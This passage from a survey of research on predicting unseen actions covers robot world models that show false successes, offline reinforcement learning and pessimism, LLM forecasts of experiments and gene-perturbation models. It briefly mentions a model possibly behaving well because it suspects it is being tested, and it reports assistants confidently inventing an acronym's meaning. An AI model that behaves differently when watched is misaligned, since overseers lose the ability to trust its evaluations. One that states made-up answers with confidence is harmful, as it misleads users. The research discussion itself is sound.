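| Kling 3.0 Omni (written instructions) | 100% | 36% |
| Wan 2.1 (written instructions) | 58% | 87% |

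The extra training, mostly on successful demonstrations, made DreamDojo far better at normal tasks, but the smaller version then showed only about half as many of the failures as before. Using a larger model did not help, and neither did fine-tuning another model, Cosmos, for longer. Wan 2.1 scored well, but in a pilot study its videos were so implausible that a success would have been hard to recognise.

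One weakness of the test is that Yang and colleagues assume the altered commands always fail. Xu and colleagues made the same kinds of alteration in a simulator, at several levels of severity, and 1,196 of 1,680 altered sequences still completed the task. The robots and tasks were different, so this doesn't give an error rate for MiraBench, but some of the successes it counts as false may be genuine.

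*WorldOracle* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by comparing predictions with what a real robot or human hand did. The team recorded 335 episodes of picking fruit, hanging towels, pouring water and pulling drawers. About 40% of the attempts in the human-operated episodes failed. Each of seven models received the opening image and the recorded actions, and had to predict the rest of the video. In one example, the real gripper misses the fruit, but the model's video shows a successful grasp.

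On AgiBot G2, one of the two robots, the best model scored 73 out of 100 for physical outcomes over the first 30 seconds and 60 over complete episodes of about two minutes. The other four models tested on this robot scored between 33 and 42 on complete episodes. These scores reflect every kind of wrong outcome, not only false successes. All the models had trained on recordings of this robot in which about 20% of the attempts were failed or poor, so that modest share was not enough to make them reliable.

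The models made most of their errors on the objects rather than the robot. In human-operated episodes, IRASim scored 79 for keeping the arm in the right place but only 29 for the objects. Cosmos 3 scored 89 and 45, and every other model had a similar gap. A model like this could easily pass the action-shuffle test, because the arm in its videos moves as commanded, but still show the fruit in a gripper that had closed on nothing.

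### Repairing a model with failures

Xu and colleagues tested whether training on the right failures could improve an already trained model. They started with Cosmos Policy, which predicts what the camera will see after an action and assigns a value to how well the action will turn out. They tested it on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated robot-arm tasks. On one group of these tasks, it gave 79% of failing action sequences a value above 0.5. Its average value was 0.601 for failures and 0.603 for successes, and its AUROC was 0.497, so its values were no better than chance at telling failures from successes.

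Their method, CureWM, takes a successful demonstration and alters its actions from some point onward. They ran each altered version and fine-tuned the model on both the failures and the versions that still worked. The share of failures to which the model gave a value above 0.5 fell to 30%, and the AUROC rose to 0.743. In three further training runs, the share was as high as 43%. The model also became more likely to reject good actions, giving a low value to 38% of successes, up from 31%.

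Matching the starting points of successes and failures seems to matter. In a separate comparison, Xu and colleagues trained one model on 140 altered demonstrations that failed and another on 140 failures from the robot's own attempts. The average values for success and failure differed by 0.124 in the first model and only 0.014 in the second. An altered demonstration shows two outcomes from the same starting point, so the action must explain the difference between them. However, the two sets of failures also differed in type and timing, which may have contributed to the result.

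Another group of LIBERO tasks shows why a low rate of false successes is not enough. The repaired model rated nearly everything there as a failure, so it gave a high value to only 2.5% of failures but also gave a low value to 99.4% of successes.

Xu and colleagues then used a real robot arm that had to pick up a cup and place it elsewhere. For 27 of 30 action sequences that failed, a video model trained only on successful demonstrations predicted videos that looked more like success than failure. After the repair, two versions of the model made this error on 10 and 12 of the 30 sequences. These counts come from a measure of image similarity that seems to exaggerate the problem. When three people judged the predicted videos for 15 of the failures, they saw success in 8 videos from the unrepaired model and in none from one of the repaired versions.

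The repair did not transfer from cups to cubes, and it sometimes made the robot perform worse. In one test in simulated kitchens, a robot opened drawers in 17 of 30 attempts, down from 28. Xu and colleagues also found no clear benefit from using the repaired model's predictions to choose among candidate actions, which would be the main reason to want such a model.

### Robots that do the familiar task instead

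Models that control robots directly can have the same fault. A vision-language-action model takes a camera image and a written instruction and produces movements, without predicting their results. If each scene in its training data comes with only one or two tasks, the image is enough to tell what to do, and the instruction adds little information.

*When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested three such models on LIBERO's ordinary tasks with the instructions removed. It then introduced LIBERO-CF, a benchmark that uses the same scenes with new instructions, which ask for something else the robot could do there.

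| Success rate in Fang and colleagues' tests | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary task, with its instruction | 97% | 94% | 97% |
| Ordinary task, no instruction | 69% | 19% | 52% |
| New instruction, did the new task | 0.4% | 10% | 13% |
| New instruction, did the old task instead | 79% | 45% | 61% |

When OpenVLA-OFT completed a task, it was almost always the old one. Difficulty alone would not explain why the robots carried out the old tasks, though some of the new ones were harder, especially those with unfamiliar objects. Removing the old task's object from the scene also raised the average success rate on one set of new instructions from 20% to 40%.

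In one group of ordinary tasks, the scene stays the same and only the instruction specifies the task. Without instructions, all three models succeeded at these tasks at most about 10% of the time. So the models can learn to depend on the instruction when the training data make it necessary.

Fang and colleagues also tried a repair that leaves the original model unchanged. They compute one movement with the instruction and one without it, and exaggerate the difference:

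movement = movement without instruction + ω × (movement with instruction − movement without it)

Setting ω above 1 gives the instruction more influence. The best version of this method uses a separately trained model for the movement without an instruction. It raised π0.5's success on the new tasks from 13% to 22%, but the robot still did the old task 36% of the time.

### Predicting where a world model will fail

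Hansen and Wang argue that errors in world models come mainly from gaps in what the training data covers, so one can predict where they will occur. To test this, they assembled 65,600 recordings (427 hours of video) of 210 simulated tasks, including walking, moving objects and playing Atari games. They trained a 350-million-parameter model on 200 of the tasks and kept 10 for testing.

The model compresses each image into a code, predicts the next code from the current one and the action, and turns the predicted code back into an image. Each stage can fail. Given an unfamiliar maze, the model may draw the walls of a maze from its training data before it has predicted anything. It may also ignore the action or, over a longer prediction, show something impossible, such as a ball reappearing in play after a point in Pong.

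Hansen and Wang propose three warning signs, none of which requires knowing the right answer:

- **Round-trip error.** They turn the predicted code into an image, encode that image again and compare the two codes. A code for a garbled scene tends not to survive this.
- **Instability.** The model produces each prediction by removing noise in several steps. They measure how much its estimate of the finished result is still changing in the later steps.
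- **Disagreement.** They repeat the prediction from different random noise and measure how much the results vary.

All three measures rise when a lot is moving in the scene, so Hansen and Wang divide them by the usual amount of motion. On 9,000 unseen short clips from the training tasks, each measure had a rank correlation of about −0.80 with the quality of the model's prediction. A correlation of −1 would mean that clips with higher values always had worse predictions.

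This is a strong result for measures that need no labels or extra training, but the clips came from familiar tasks in simulators. The measures might also fail to detect when robot models falsely predict success, because an ordinary-looking grasp could remain intact after the round trip and appear every time, whatever the random noise.

Hansen and Wang tested the effect of coverage more directly by changing how often the model trained on each recording. The 20 tasks with the most video supplied 26% of all frames, and the 20 with the least supplied 0.7%. When they continued training with equal time on every task, the action-shuffle ratio rose by 0.29 on average and predictions improved. When they balanced the tasks only for the image encoder and trained the predictor on the original mix, the ratio rose by 0.02.

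To collect new data for the 10 new tasks, the researchers had the model simulate many possible action sequences, and the robot carried out the one with the highest round-trip error so that it gathered data where the model was weakest. They compared this method with other ways of collecting 50 recordings per task. The table gives prediction quality in decibels relative to repeating the last image, and a planning score from 0 to 1, on which acting at random scores 0.118.

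| Data for the new tasks, from Hansen and Wang | Prediction quality | Planning score |
|---|---|---|
| None | −12.5 | 0.276 |
| The robot does nothing | +0.7 | 0.163 |
| Random actions | +2.7 | 0.228 |
| Actions with the highest predicted error | +3.0 | 0.325 |
| Expert demonstrations | +2.8 | 0.362 |
| People playing freely | +3.9 | 0.362 |
| All of these | +4.0 | 0.390 |

Targeted data collection led to planning scores about 90% as high as those from expert or human data, and it didn't require anyone to know how to do the tasks.

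Adding data from a robot that does nothing greatly improved the predictions but made planning worse than adding no data, probably because recordings of a single action don't show what the other actions do. The action-shuffle ratio also rose, from 1.29 to 1.55, so that test would have wrongly suggested that planning had improved. However, the planning scores are based on only three attempts per task, so the smaller differences between rows may be noise.

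### Why picking the best prediction makes errors worse

A planner uses a world model to simulate many possible actions, then carries out the one with the best predicted result. Choosing actions this way makes the model's errors matter more than one would expect from its average accuracy.

Suppose a robot has ten possible actions, all worthless, so that each has a true value of 0. The model's estimate for each is off by a random amount, drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. No single estimate is biased. But the planner takes the highest of the ten, and the expected value of the highest is

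∫ x × 10 φ(x) Φ(x)⁹ dx ≈ 1.54

Here φ(x) is the density of the normal distribution at x, and Φ(x) is the probability of a value below x. Any of the ten errors can be the largest, which gives the factor of 10, and the other nine must be below x, which gives the ninth power. So on average the planner predicts a gain of 1.54 from an action that is worth nothing. This rises to 2.51 with 100 actions and 3.24 with 1,000.

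The effect depends on the errors differing between actions. If a model overrated every action by the same amount, the planner would still choose the right one. Unseen actions are a problem because the model's errors on them tend to be larger than its errors on familiar actions. Suppose the example had an eleventh action, with so many records that the model predicts its true value of 1 exactly. The planner would still choose a worthless action whenever the highest of the ten errors was above 1, which happens 82% of the time.

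Offline reinforcement learning constantly faces this problem because it tries to learn the best way to act from a fixed set of records, without trying anything new. In 2019 Fujimoto, Meger and Precup described how its algorithms assign unrealistic values to actions missing from the data, and called this extrapolation error. Their solution considers only actions similar to those in the records.

When a task takes several steps, the errors can accumulate. Many algorithms estimate the value of an action with a version of this rule:

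value of action = immediate reward + value of the best action in the next situation

Using the value of the best-looking action at each step repeats the selection effect, and the errors add up. Suppose each situation offers ten worthless actions, with fresh errors as before. The last situation looks worth 1.54, the one before it 3.08, and one ten steps from the end more than 15. A robot that could try the actions would soon discover the mistake, but an algorithm limited to a fixed set of records cannot try them.

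### Pessimism

The standard remedy is to reduce each estimate by an amount that reflects its uncertainty, and choose the action with the highest result:

score = estimated value − uncertainty penalty

Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, explain what this guarantees when the penalty for each action is at least as large as the error in its estimate.

1. The chosen action is then truly worth at least its score.
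2. Its score is at least as high as the best action's score, since otherwise the planner would have chosen the best action.
3. The best action's score is below its true value by at most twice its penalty, once for the error and once for the penalty itself.
4. So the planner loses at most twice the best action's penalty by choosing as it does.

The loss now depends only on the model's uncertainty about the best action, no matter how much it overestimates the others. In the example with eleven actions, a penalty of twice the standard deviation lowers the estimated value of each worthless action by 2 and leaves the familiar one unchanged. A worthless action is then chosen only if its error is above 3, and the chance that any of the ten has such an error is about 1%.

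The same reasoning applies to actions other than the best one. If the data has no records of the best action but many of a fairly good one, the planner will do nearly as well as if it had chosen the fairly good one.

For tasks with many steps, Jiang and Xie give bounds that grow with √(C/n), where n is the number of records and C measures how much more often a policy (a rule for choosing actions) would reach certain situations and actions than the records do. For a single choice, C is 1 divided by the action's share of the records, so C/n is 1 divided by the number of times the action occurs. For example, an action that makes up 5% of 10,000 records occurs 500 times, so C is 20 and C/n is 1/500. Pessimism makes the bound depend only on the C of the policy one wants to match, rather than on the largest C among all the policies considered. If the records never include an action that this policy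 needs, its C is infinite and there is no guarantee.

The guarantee also requires that the penalties be as large as the errors and that the type of model be able to represent the true values. Both are hard to ensure with neural networks, which can be very confident far from their training data.

### When pessimism rejects a good action

One objection to pessimistic planning is that the planner will rarely choose an unseen action, even a very good one. Suppose it must choose between a familiar action worth exactly 1 and an unseen action worth 2, and its estimate of the unseen action's value again has a standard deviation of 1. Without a penalty, the planner chooses the unseen action 84% of the time, but subtracting a penalty of 2 from the estimate reduces this to 16%.

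The invented hospital is an even clearer case. Drug A cured 30 of its 100 patients over 65, so a cautious lower estimate of its cure rate is a little over 20%. No patient over 65 took drug B, so from the records alone its cure rate for them could be as low as zero. A pessimist therefore gives every older patient drug A and never collects the missing data on drug B, although each of the assumptions used earlier to fill that gap favoured drug B.

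Jiang and Xie accept that pessimism keeps decisions within the existing data, whereas optimism encourages exploration. They also distinguish protecting the worst possible result from limiting regret, which is the amount lost compared with the best choice. The two goals can lead to opposite decisions. Suppose drug A cures exactly 30% of patients, while drug B's cure rate could be anything from 0% to 100%. Giving everyone A guarantees a 30% cure rate, but falls 70 percentage points short of the best choice if B always works. Giving everyone B falls at most 30 points short. Giving B to a random 70% of patients limits the loss to 21 points and also provides the missing data on B. Few doctors would accept this with so little evidence, and the calculation would change if B might kill patients. But the example shows that whether to avoid unseen actions depends on the chosen goal, not on uncertainty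 alone.

When trying actions does little harm, a planner can favor uncertain ones in order to learn. Hansen and Wang's robot chose the actions with the highest predicted error for this reason, whereas a pessimistic planner would have subtracted that error from each action's score.

Another approach is to improve the model so that the planner has fewer errors to exploit. *Learning Counterfactual World Models for Embodied Reasoning under Partial Observability* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) trains a model on several alternative actions from the same starting point. The training separates the model's internal representations of two futures that lead to different outcomes, even when the images look alike, such as when a push may or may not have moved an object hidden from the camera. The planner then chooses the action with the highest predicted value, with no penalty for uncertainty.

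On a simulated pushing task with hidden objects, the success rate was 75%, compared with 65% for the best of five other models. In a simulated kitchen, 9.7% of planning failures involved choosing a future with a high predicted value and a low actual one, down from 18.4%. None of the five other models was a pessimistic planner, so the experiment does not show which approach is better. Zhou and Zhang also trained the model with a simulator that could run each alternative and return its outcome. This removed part of the problem, because the training data then included actions that would otherwise have been missing.

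## How well models predict experiments they have not seen

Measuring a prediction's accuracy requires a true answer to compare it with, which ordinary records can supply if some people took the action. *Estimating and evaluating counterfactual prediction models* (Boyer, Dahabreh and Steingrimsson, 2025) shows how to estimate the error a model would make if everyone took the action, even when the model's formula is wrong. One of its methods gives more weight to people who took the action when similar people rarely did, so that they also represent the similar people who did not.

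Suppose the invented hospital's model gives every patient under 65 on drug B an 80% chance of recovery. Its average squared error on the 100 who received B is 0.16. If the hospital had recorded fitness, it would know that 80 of its 120 fit patients received B, but only 20 of its 80 frail ones. Each fit patient on B would then count 1.5 times (120 ÷ 80) and each frail one 4 times (80 ÷ 20), which raises the average error to 0.22, the error the model would make if all 200 took B. None of the 100 patients over 65 received B, so their weight would be 100 ÷ 0 and the method gives no estimate. The answer for them has to come from outside the records.

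### Finding something to check against

Researchers can test a model on actions held back from its training data. They might collect results for 500 actions, train the model on 400 and test it on the other 100. This gives many test cases with measured answers, but all 500 actions come from people with similar ideas about what was worth trying. If two actions are nearly the same and only one is held back, the model is tested on something very similar to what it trained on.

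Another option is to wait for new experiments and test the model on results published after its training data end. This is mainly meant to prevent leakage, where the answer to a test question reaches the model beforehand through its training data or the prompt. Leakage can still happen if somebody disclosed the results early, for instance in a conference talk. A new experiment may also test a familiar action. The hundredth trial of cash payments to poor families, for example, would still resemble the previous 99.

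Sometimes researchers can run the counterfactual, as they do with robot simulators and with altered rules of arithmetic or chess. This gives reliable answers, but it works only for systems that someone can rerun, which excludes a country such as Iceland.

We can check a model's answers against each other even when no true answer exists. Suppose someone asks a model, in separate conversations, how likely traffic in Reykjavik is to fall if Iceland auctions car permits, and how likely it is not to fall. The model answers 70% and 50%. Exactly one outcome must happen, so the probabilities should add up to 100%, and at least one answer is wrong. The table compares the total squared error of the two answers with that of a corrected pair.

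| Forecasts for "falls" and "does not fall" | Error if traffic falls | Error if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 70% and 50% | 0.3² + 0.5² = 0.34 | 0.7² + 0.5² = 0.74 |
| 60% and 40% | 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32 | 0.6² + 0.6² = 0.72 |

The corrected forecasts do better whatever happens, so we can tell without holding an auction that the original ones were worse than they needed to be. But a model passes the consistency check whether it answers 99% and 1% or 1% and 99%, so passing doesn't show that its forecasts are good.

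### Early forecasts of experiments

In 2024, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues published the best-known early result in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*. They collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans and had GPT-4 simulate how such people would respond in each condition. They used the difference between the simulated answers in two conditions as the predicted effect. The predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with 476 real effects and were at least as accurate as those of human forecasters.

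In their later paper, *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments*, Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) report that the correlation remained high for studies not yet published or posted when GPT-4's training data ended. It was lower, though still comparable to expert forecasters', on 606 effects from 15 megastudies, which are large experiments that compare many interventions.

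Correlation does not measure whether predicted effects are the right size. If three messages actually shift opinion by 1, 2 and 3 points and a model predicts 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is a perfect 1. The economist Bickley notes in a commentary on the 2026 paper that GPT-4's predicted effects were about twice the real ones. Such predictions are good enough for picking the best of several messages, but not for deciding whether any of them is worth paying for. People also overestimate effects on average, as DellaVigna and Vivalt found across 100 projects in *Forecasting Social Science* (2025).

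*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models could tell a study's real abstract from a version with altered findings. According to The Decoder's *LLMs can outperform neuroscientists at predicting research outcomes*, the models were right 81.4% of the time, compared with 63.4% for 171 neuroscientists and 50% for guessing. Neuroscience News' *AI Outperforms Experts in Predicting Study Outcomes* reports that a model with extra training in neuroscience reached 86%.

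Choosing between two given answers is easier than working out what will happen in an experiment. *SciPredict* (April 2026) tested models on 405 tasks from recent studies in physics, chemistry and biology. The models were right only about 20% of the time, though some still did better than people. Models released since then may score higher.

Other early results were similarly mixed. *Can large language models help predict results* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) compared predictions with the results of one large study of emotions and gender. The correlation was 0.89 for GPT-4, 0.87 for 119 experts and 0.07 for GPT-3.5. Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) tested forecasts of 276 field experiments and found them about 78% accurate. *Simulating Public Opinion* notes that accuracy was lower for studies about gender and for studies outside Western countries.

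*The AI interviewer* summarises a replication of 154 psychology experiments that is more informative about new combinations. GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, where one factor changes the effect of another. Someone filling the hospital's empty cell needs to know about interactions, such as a drug working in young patients but not in old ones.

### Current models on trials after their cut-off

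The most thorough test of recent models is *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026). Economists often register a plan before they run an experiment. Vivalt gave models the plans of studies, mostly randomised trials, whose results first appeared in 2026, and asked them to predict the size of each effect. One language model wrote the questions from the plans and another reviewed them, both without access to the results. Vivalt then matched the questions to published findings and discarded poor matches, which left 1,459 effects from 36 papers.

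Forecasts and results are in standard deviations, a measure of how much an outcome varies between people. For something that half of people do, such as voting, 0.1 standard deviations is 5 percentage points. GPT-6 Astra's median error was 0.053 standard deviations. The table gives average squared errors for results published from May 2026 onwards. The last column covers fewer questions and subtracts the error from chance variation in the trials, which even a perfect forecaster could not avoid.

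| Forecast in Vivalt's test | Squared error, 862 effects | Without chance variation, 538 effects |
|---|---|---|
| No effect, every time | 0.040 | 0.038 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.035 | 0.032 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.030 | 0.025 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.023 | 0.015 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.021 | 0.015 |

In the last column, GPT-6 Astra's error is less than half that of either simple rule. The models also gave ranges meant to contain 80% of the results. The ranges contained 75–83% of the results for five of the six models and 65% for GPT-5.1. Repeating a request gave nearly the same forecasts, with an average correlation of 97%.

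To guard against leakage, Vivalt gave the models no web access and tested each one only on results released after its reported cut-off. Vivalt also searched talks, abstracts, CVs and news reports for earlier disclosures, and excluded any paper whose results had been disclosed. The models were also asked whether they recalled a result. They reported recalling none from the papers in the sample but some from the excluded papers, so they could recognise at least some leaked results.

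On the full set from January 2026, GPT-5.1's squared error was about half that of using the average effect in the other papers as the forecast (0.040 against 0.075). Leaked results are unlikely to explain this, because the model's training data end in September 2024, more than a year before any of the results came out.

The sample probably favours the models in other ways. Only about a tenth of the 14,103 original questions reached the main analysis, because most had no matching result in the papers or failed later checks. Vivalt also selected studies with detailed plans, and the models tended to do better when the plan was longer. Longer plans may describe the intervention more clearly, or may come from researchers who already had a good idea of what would happen.

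### Two vaccination trials

A model that is accurate on average can still forecast a particular trial badly. Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions*, simulated the participants of two experiments on COVID-19 vaccination, one in Sweden and one in rural Ghana. They used GPT-4o and four open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, all far weaker than the models in Vivalt's main comparison.

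In Sweden, a payment of 200 kronor raised vaccination by 4.7 percentage points among the participants set aside for testing. After fine-tuning on other vaccination experiments and surveys, the four open models predicted changes of 45, 20, 8 and −5 points.

Batistoni and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on pilot data from a fifth of the trial's participants. This made the predicted vaccination rates look realistic, but the predicted effects mostly copied the pilot's. For the Swedish payment, the pilot showed an increase of 1.6 points, and the models predicted 1.6 to 2.8. The table gives the typical error across all treatments in each trial.

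| Typical error in the predicted effects, percentage points | Sweden | Ghana |
|---|---|---|
| Models fine-tuned on the pilot | 2.3–3.0 | 6.1–13.3 |
| The pilot's own results | 1.7 | 11.9 |
| No effect, every time | 2.3 | 10.2 |
| Error that chance alone could produce | up to 3.5 | up to 14.3 |

All the models in the first row were within the range of chance, as was the forecast of no effect, so being within that range does not show that a model succeeded. Trials of this size could not distinguish a model that had learned the treatments' effects from one that had learned nothing about them.

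GPT-4o's one apparent success was its prediction that the Swedish payment would raise vaccination by 4.2 points, the figure in the published paper. The figure for the test participants was 4.7, so GPT-4o may have been recalling the paper. The open model OLMo 2 did not reproduce the result, even though its public training data include the Swedish trial. Having a result in its training data therefore does not guarantee that a model will forecast it correctly, though it is a reason to distrust a correct forecast.

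A study of foreign-policy decisions has the same weakness. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) simulated groups of advisers with GPT-4o. The treatments moved the simulated and human groups in the same direction in five of six comparisons, but coin tosses would do at least that well 11% of the time. The human results had also been public since 2022. In the human experiments, discussion had not significantly weakened the biases that people showed on their own, so anyone who assumed that groups behave like individuals would have forecast the groups well.

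### Realistic answers with the wrong effects

When no experiment is available, researchers often judge a simulation by whether its answers resemble those of real people. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, tested this approach using an experiment that tried eleven ways of changing attitudes and behaviour on climate change, with 59,508 people in 62 countries. Three small, older models simulated each participant's answers. Their average error was 24 to 26 points on a 100-point scale, close to the 23 to 24 points of two simple regressions. But when estimating the effects of the interventions, the models were off by about 9 points and the regressions by about 4. The regressions had the advantage of being fitted to the human data, so the more important finding is that judging the models by the realism of their answers would have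 missed this gap.

Making the simulated answers more realistic could make the predicted effects less accurate. When Li and Ji added examples from similar respondents to the prompt, all three models matched individuals better, but the errors in the predicted effects rose in eight of nine comparisons. For Claude 3 Haiku's predictions of climate-friendly action, the error rose from 8 points to 44. One cause seems to be that the models link belief and action too strongly. The correlation between the two was 0.39 in one model's simulated answers, compared with only 0.11 in the human data.

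Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, fine-tuned a model on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments. On entirely new studies, the distribution of its answers matched people's 26% better than before fine-tuning. The model did generalise to new studies, but a treatment effect is a difference between responses, so predicting responses better doesn't necessarily mean predicting effects better.

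### Switching off genes

Biologists can change the activity of one gene in a cell and measure how thousands of others respond. There are too many genes, combinations and cell types to test them all, so researchers have trained large neural networks to predict the results of untested changes. To check the networks, they leave some of these changes, called perturbations, out of the training data and compare the predictions with measurements.

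In 2025 Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders compared such networks with linear models, which predict each response as a weighted sum of a few numbers. According to *How Far Can Linear Go?* (2026), they found that a linear model fitted to the training perturbations could match or beat the networks on the held-out ones. The networks it matched or beat included foundation models, which had already been trained on large collections of single-cell data.

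Simple methods do well partly because some genes respond to almost any perturbation. If a gene responds to 90 of 100 perturbations, a model that always predicts a response is right 90% of the time, but it is useless to a biologist who wants to know which perturbations don't affect that gene. *Plausibility Is Not Prediction* (2026) therefore recommends scoring the predictions for each gene separately, so that a model has to distinguish between perturbations to score well.

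Critics of the 2025 comparison also focused on its scoring. *Diversity by Design* (2025) argues that common measures can mislead and can hide mode collapse, in which a network predicts nearly the same response to everything. The title of a reply cited in *AmbiModBench* (2026) states that deep models "do outperform uninformative baselines on well-calibrated metrics". The comparison and the reply may both be right, since an uninformative baseline, such as the average response, is easier to beat than a linear model fitted to the data.

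Linear models have still outperformed deep networks in some later comparisons. In one comparison in *Learning Adaptive Perturbation-Conditioned Contexts for Robust Transcriptional Response Prediction* (2026), a linear model's predictions had a correlation of 0.515 with the measured changes, compared with 0.460 for the best deep network. The linear model used representations of genes from a language model, which probably helped because they carry information about what genes do in any type of cell. *The Delta Gap* (November 2026) also found that a simple linear model outperformed every deep network it tested.

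*OCCAM* (2026), also from November, introduces a network that does better. It was best at telling perturbations apart in all three of its test settings, ahead of four simple baselines. But across all measures, it came first in only 5 of 12 comparisons with the other networks and the baselines. In the hardest setting, which combined a new type of cell with a new measuring technique, all five networks had average errors of 0.14 to 0.20, more than ten times the 0.014 of a rule that predicts the level in untreated cells. Much of that error may come from the technique rather than the biology.

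### Predicting a model's own answers

A language model's behaviour is much easier to test than a cell's or a country's, because anyone with access can change the prompt and run the model again. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues used this to build a large set of "what if" questions with measured answers in *Would This Change Your Answer?* (August 2026).

In one example, researchers gave Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, a short program that defines a function for random numbers with inputs "max" and "min". The names suggest a range, but the code adds the two inputs together in a way that produces numbers above "max". The model described the range wrongly in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b" and changed nothing else, it made the mistake in 1 of 30.

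An AI agent found thousands of such behaviours in ordinary conversations and tested possible causes by editing the prompts. Each test became a yes-or-no question about whether the edit would change how often the behaviour occurs. The answer was yes if the rate moved by at least 50 percentage points and no if it moved by at most 15. These are interventional questions, as defined earlier, because every rerun involves fresh random choices and the tests measure a change in a rate.

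Other models could predict the answers fairly well from the conversation alone. On 1,294 questions about Gemma, Claude Opus 4.8 had an AUROC of 0.81, GPT-5.5 0.82 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.79. Giving them tools that read Gemma's internal activity did not help, and two of the three tools made Gemini's predictions clearly worse.

Karvonen and colleagues also trained two models to answer such questions about themselves. Both improved substantially, including on conversations from a different source, and ended up about as accurate as Claude Opus 4.8. To test whether a model has inside information about its own behaviour, the researchers trained two small models on questions about themselves and about each other. Each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. The training seems to have taught them facts about how a model behaves that another model could learn equally well.

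The questions are cleaner than most real ones, because the researchers dropped edits with middling effects, edits that changed several things at once, and behaviours that shifted for no clear reason. They also point out that nobody needs these predictions, because running the edited prompt gives the answer. The test is useful as practice for questions that nobody can check this way, such as whether a model behaved well because it suspected it was being tested.

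### New studies of familiar actions

A test can count as out-of-distribution because the study, the gene or the date is new, even if the training data contain very similar cases. The model can then succeed by interpolation, estimating a value from known cases on either side. Batistoni and colleagues raise this possibility about models fine-tuned on huge collections of experiments. Those models do well within families of closely related studies, and models with only about a billion parameters achieve much of the same accuracy from the same data. Such results support a much narrower claim than the one quoted in *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025), that a model can predict behaviour "in any experiment expressible in language".

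Trials that can differ in 20 yes-or-no features have over a million possible versions, so almost every trial is a new combination of features. Pointing out that the exact case was missing from the training data is therefore not a sufficient answer.

Interpolation can still be very useful. A city that wants to copy its neighbour's fuel tax needs this kind of prediction. But it is harder than it sounds, because a model has to identify which cases are similar in the ways that matter. *The Delta Gap* measured this for genes. Copying the responses of the most similar training perturbations would have scored 0.592 if they had been picked using the true answers. When they were picked using a network's own predictions, the score was only about a third of that. The linear model scored 0.267. The networks were therefore far from making full use of the familiar cases.

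A test of how well a model predicts the effects of unseen actions is most informative when past results suggest the wrong answer. Suppose ten trials of reminder letters each raised attendance at a clinic by 2 to 4 percentage points. A model that predicts a rise of 3 points for an eleventh trial will probably be right, but so will anyone who takes the average. Now suppose the eleventh letter comes from a debt collector, and attendance falls by 5 points. A model that predicted the fall must have used something other than the average effect of past letters. It could get one such case right by luck, so a good test needs many of them, with trials large enough to distinguish a fall of 5 points from a rise of 3. The test should also report accuracy separately for actions close to the training data and actions far from it.

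Vivalt's test meets some of these conditions. It has hundreds of effects and strong protection against leakage, and the models clearly beat both simple rules. However, the average effect in the other papers is a weak baseline, because those papers study different interventions. Vivalt also reports a stronger baseline, which predicts each study from all the other studies of the same intervention and outcome. Its median error was 0.093, compared with 0.053 for GPT-6 Astra, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the baseline's comes from an older and different set of studies. The test would be more informative about unseen actions if it compared the models with forecasts based on each trial's closest predecessors, and if the models still did better where those predecessors were misleading.

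## Why wrong answers sound fluent and confident

A wrong forecast about an unseen action usually reads as well as a right one. Suppose an assistant answers the question about permit auctions in Iceland with "Car ownership would fall by 12% in the first year." The sentence is grammatical, gives an exact figure and sounds like an economist wrote it, and it would read the same even if nothing in the training data supported the figure.

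### Fluency, probability and belief

Fluent wording, high token probability and justified belief are different things, but they are easy to confuse. Token probability is the probability a model gives to each word or piece of a word, given the text before it. The forecast about car ownership has eleven tokens. Suppose the model gave 7% to the number 12, the token that carries the forecast, and 95% to each of the other ten. The average token probability would still be 87%.

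A low probability can also be misleading. If a model puts 90% on traffic falling but divides this equally among three ways of saying so, each wording gets only 30%.

Even when a model assigns a high probability to the claim itself, the belief is justified only if it rests on evidence that bears on the question. A model may favour a false claim because many people repeat it. Post-training can also raise probabilities without adding knowledge. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, compared four families of small open models before and after a stage of post-training that teaches a model to favour preferred responses over rejected ones. On multiple-choice questions, the gap between the models' average probability for their chosen option and their accuracy grew by 9 percentage points, while their accuracy hardly changed. The ReLU theorem and the effects of unfamiliar fine-tuning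 examples, described earlier, also show how confidence can arise without evidence.

Wrong answers can still have correct grammar and a confident tone because the training data contains many examples of both. Many reports about taxes, prices and rainfall contain "fall by" followed by a number and a percent sign, so a model trained with log loss learns that pattern very well, but no report gives the effect of an Icelandic auction. The confident tone is common because people who write explanations mostly believe they know the subject.

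In November 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three assistants what PGGB stands for (*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, 2026). ChatGPT suggested "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", DeepSeek suggested "Perfect Guard Group Buy", and Claude suggested an investment fund whose name did not fit the letters. All three were wrong, and none said it did not know.

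### Why generating is harder than judging

Kalai and colleagues argue that next-word training produces such errors even if the training text contains no falsehoods. Their proof compares writing an answer with the simpler task of judging whether a given answer is valid.

1. Divide all plausible answers into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. The training data contain only valid answers.
2. Build a test for a judge. Half of its items come from the same distribution as the training data, and half are errors picked at random, each equally likely.
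3. Use the language model as the judge. It accepts an answer if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and rejects it otherwise.
4. Compare how often the judge is wrong with how often the model writes an error.

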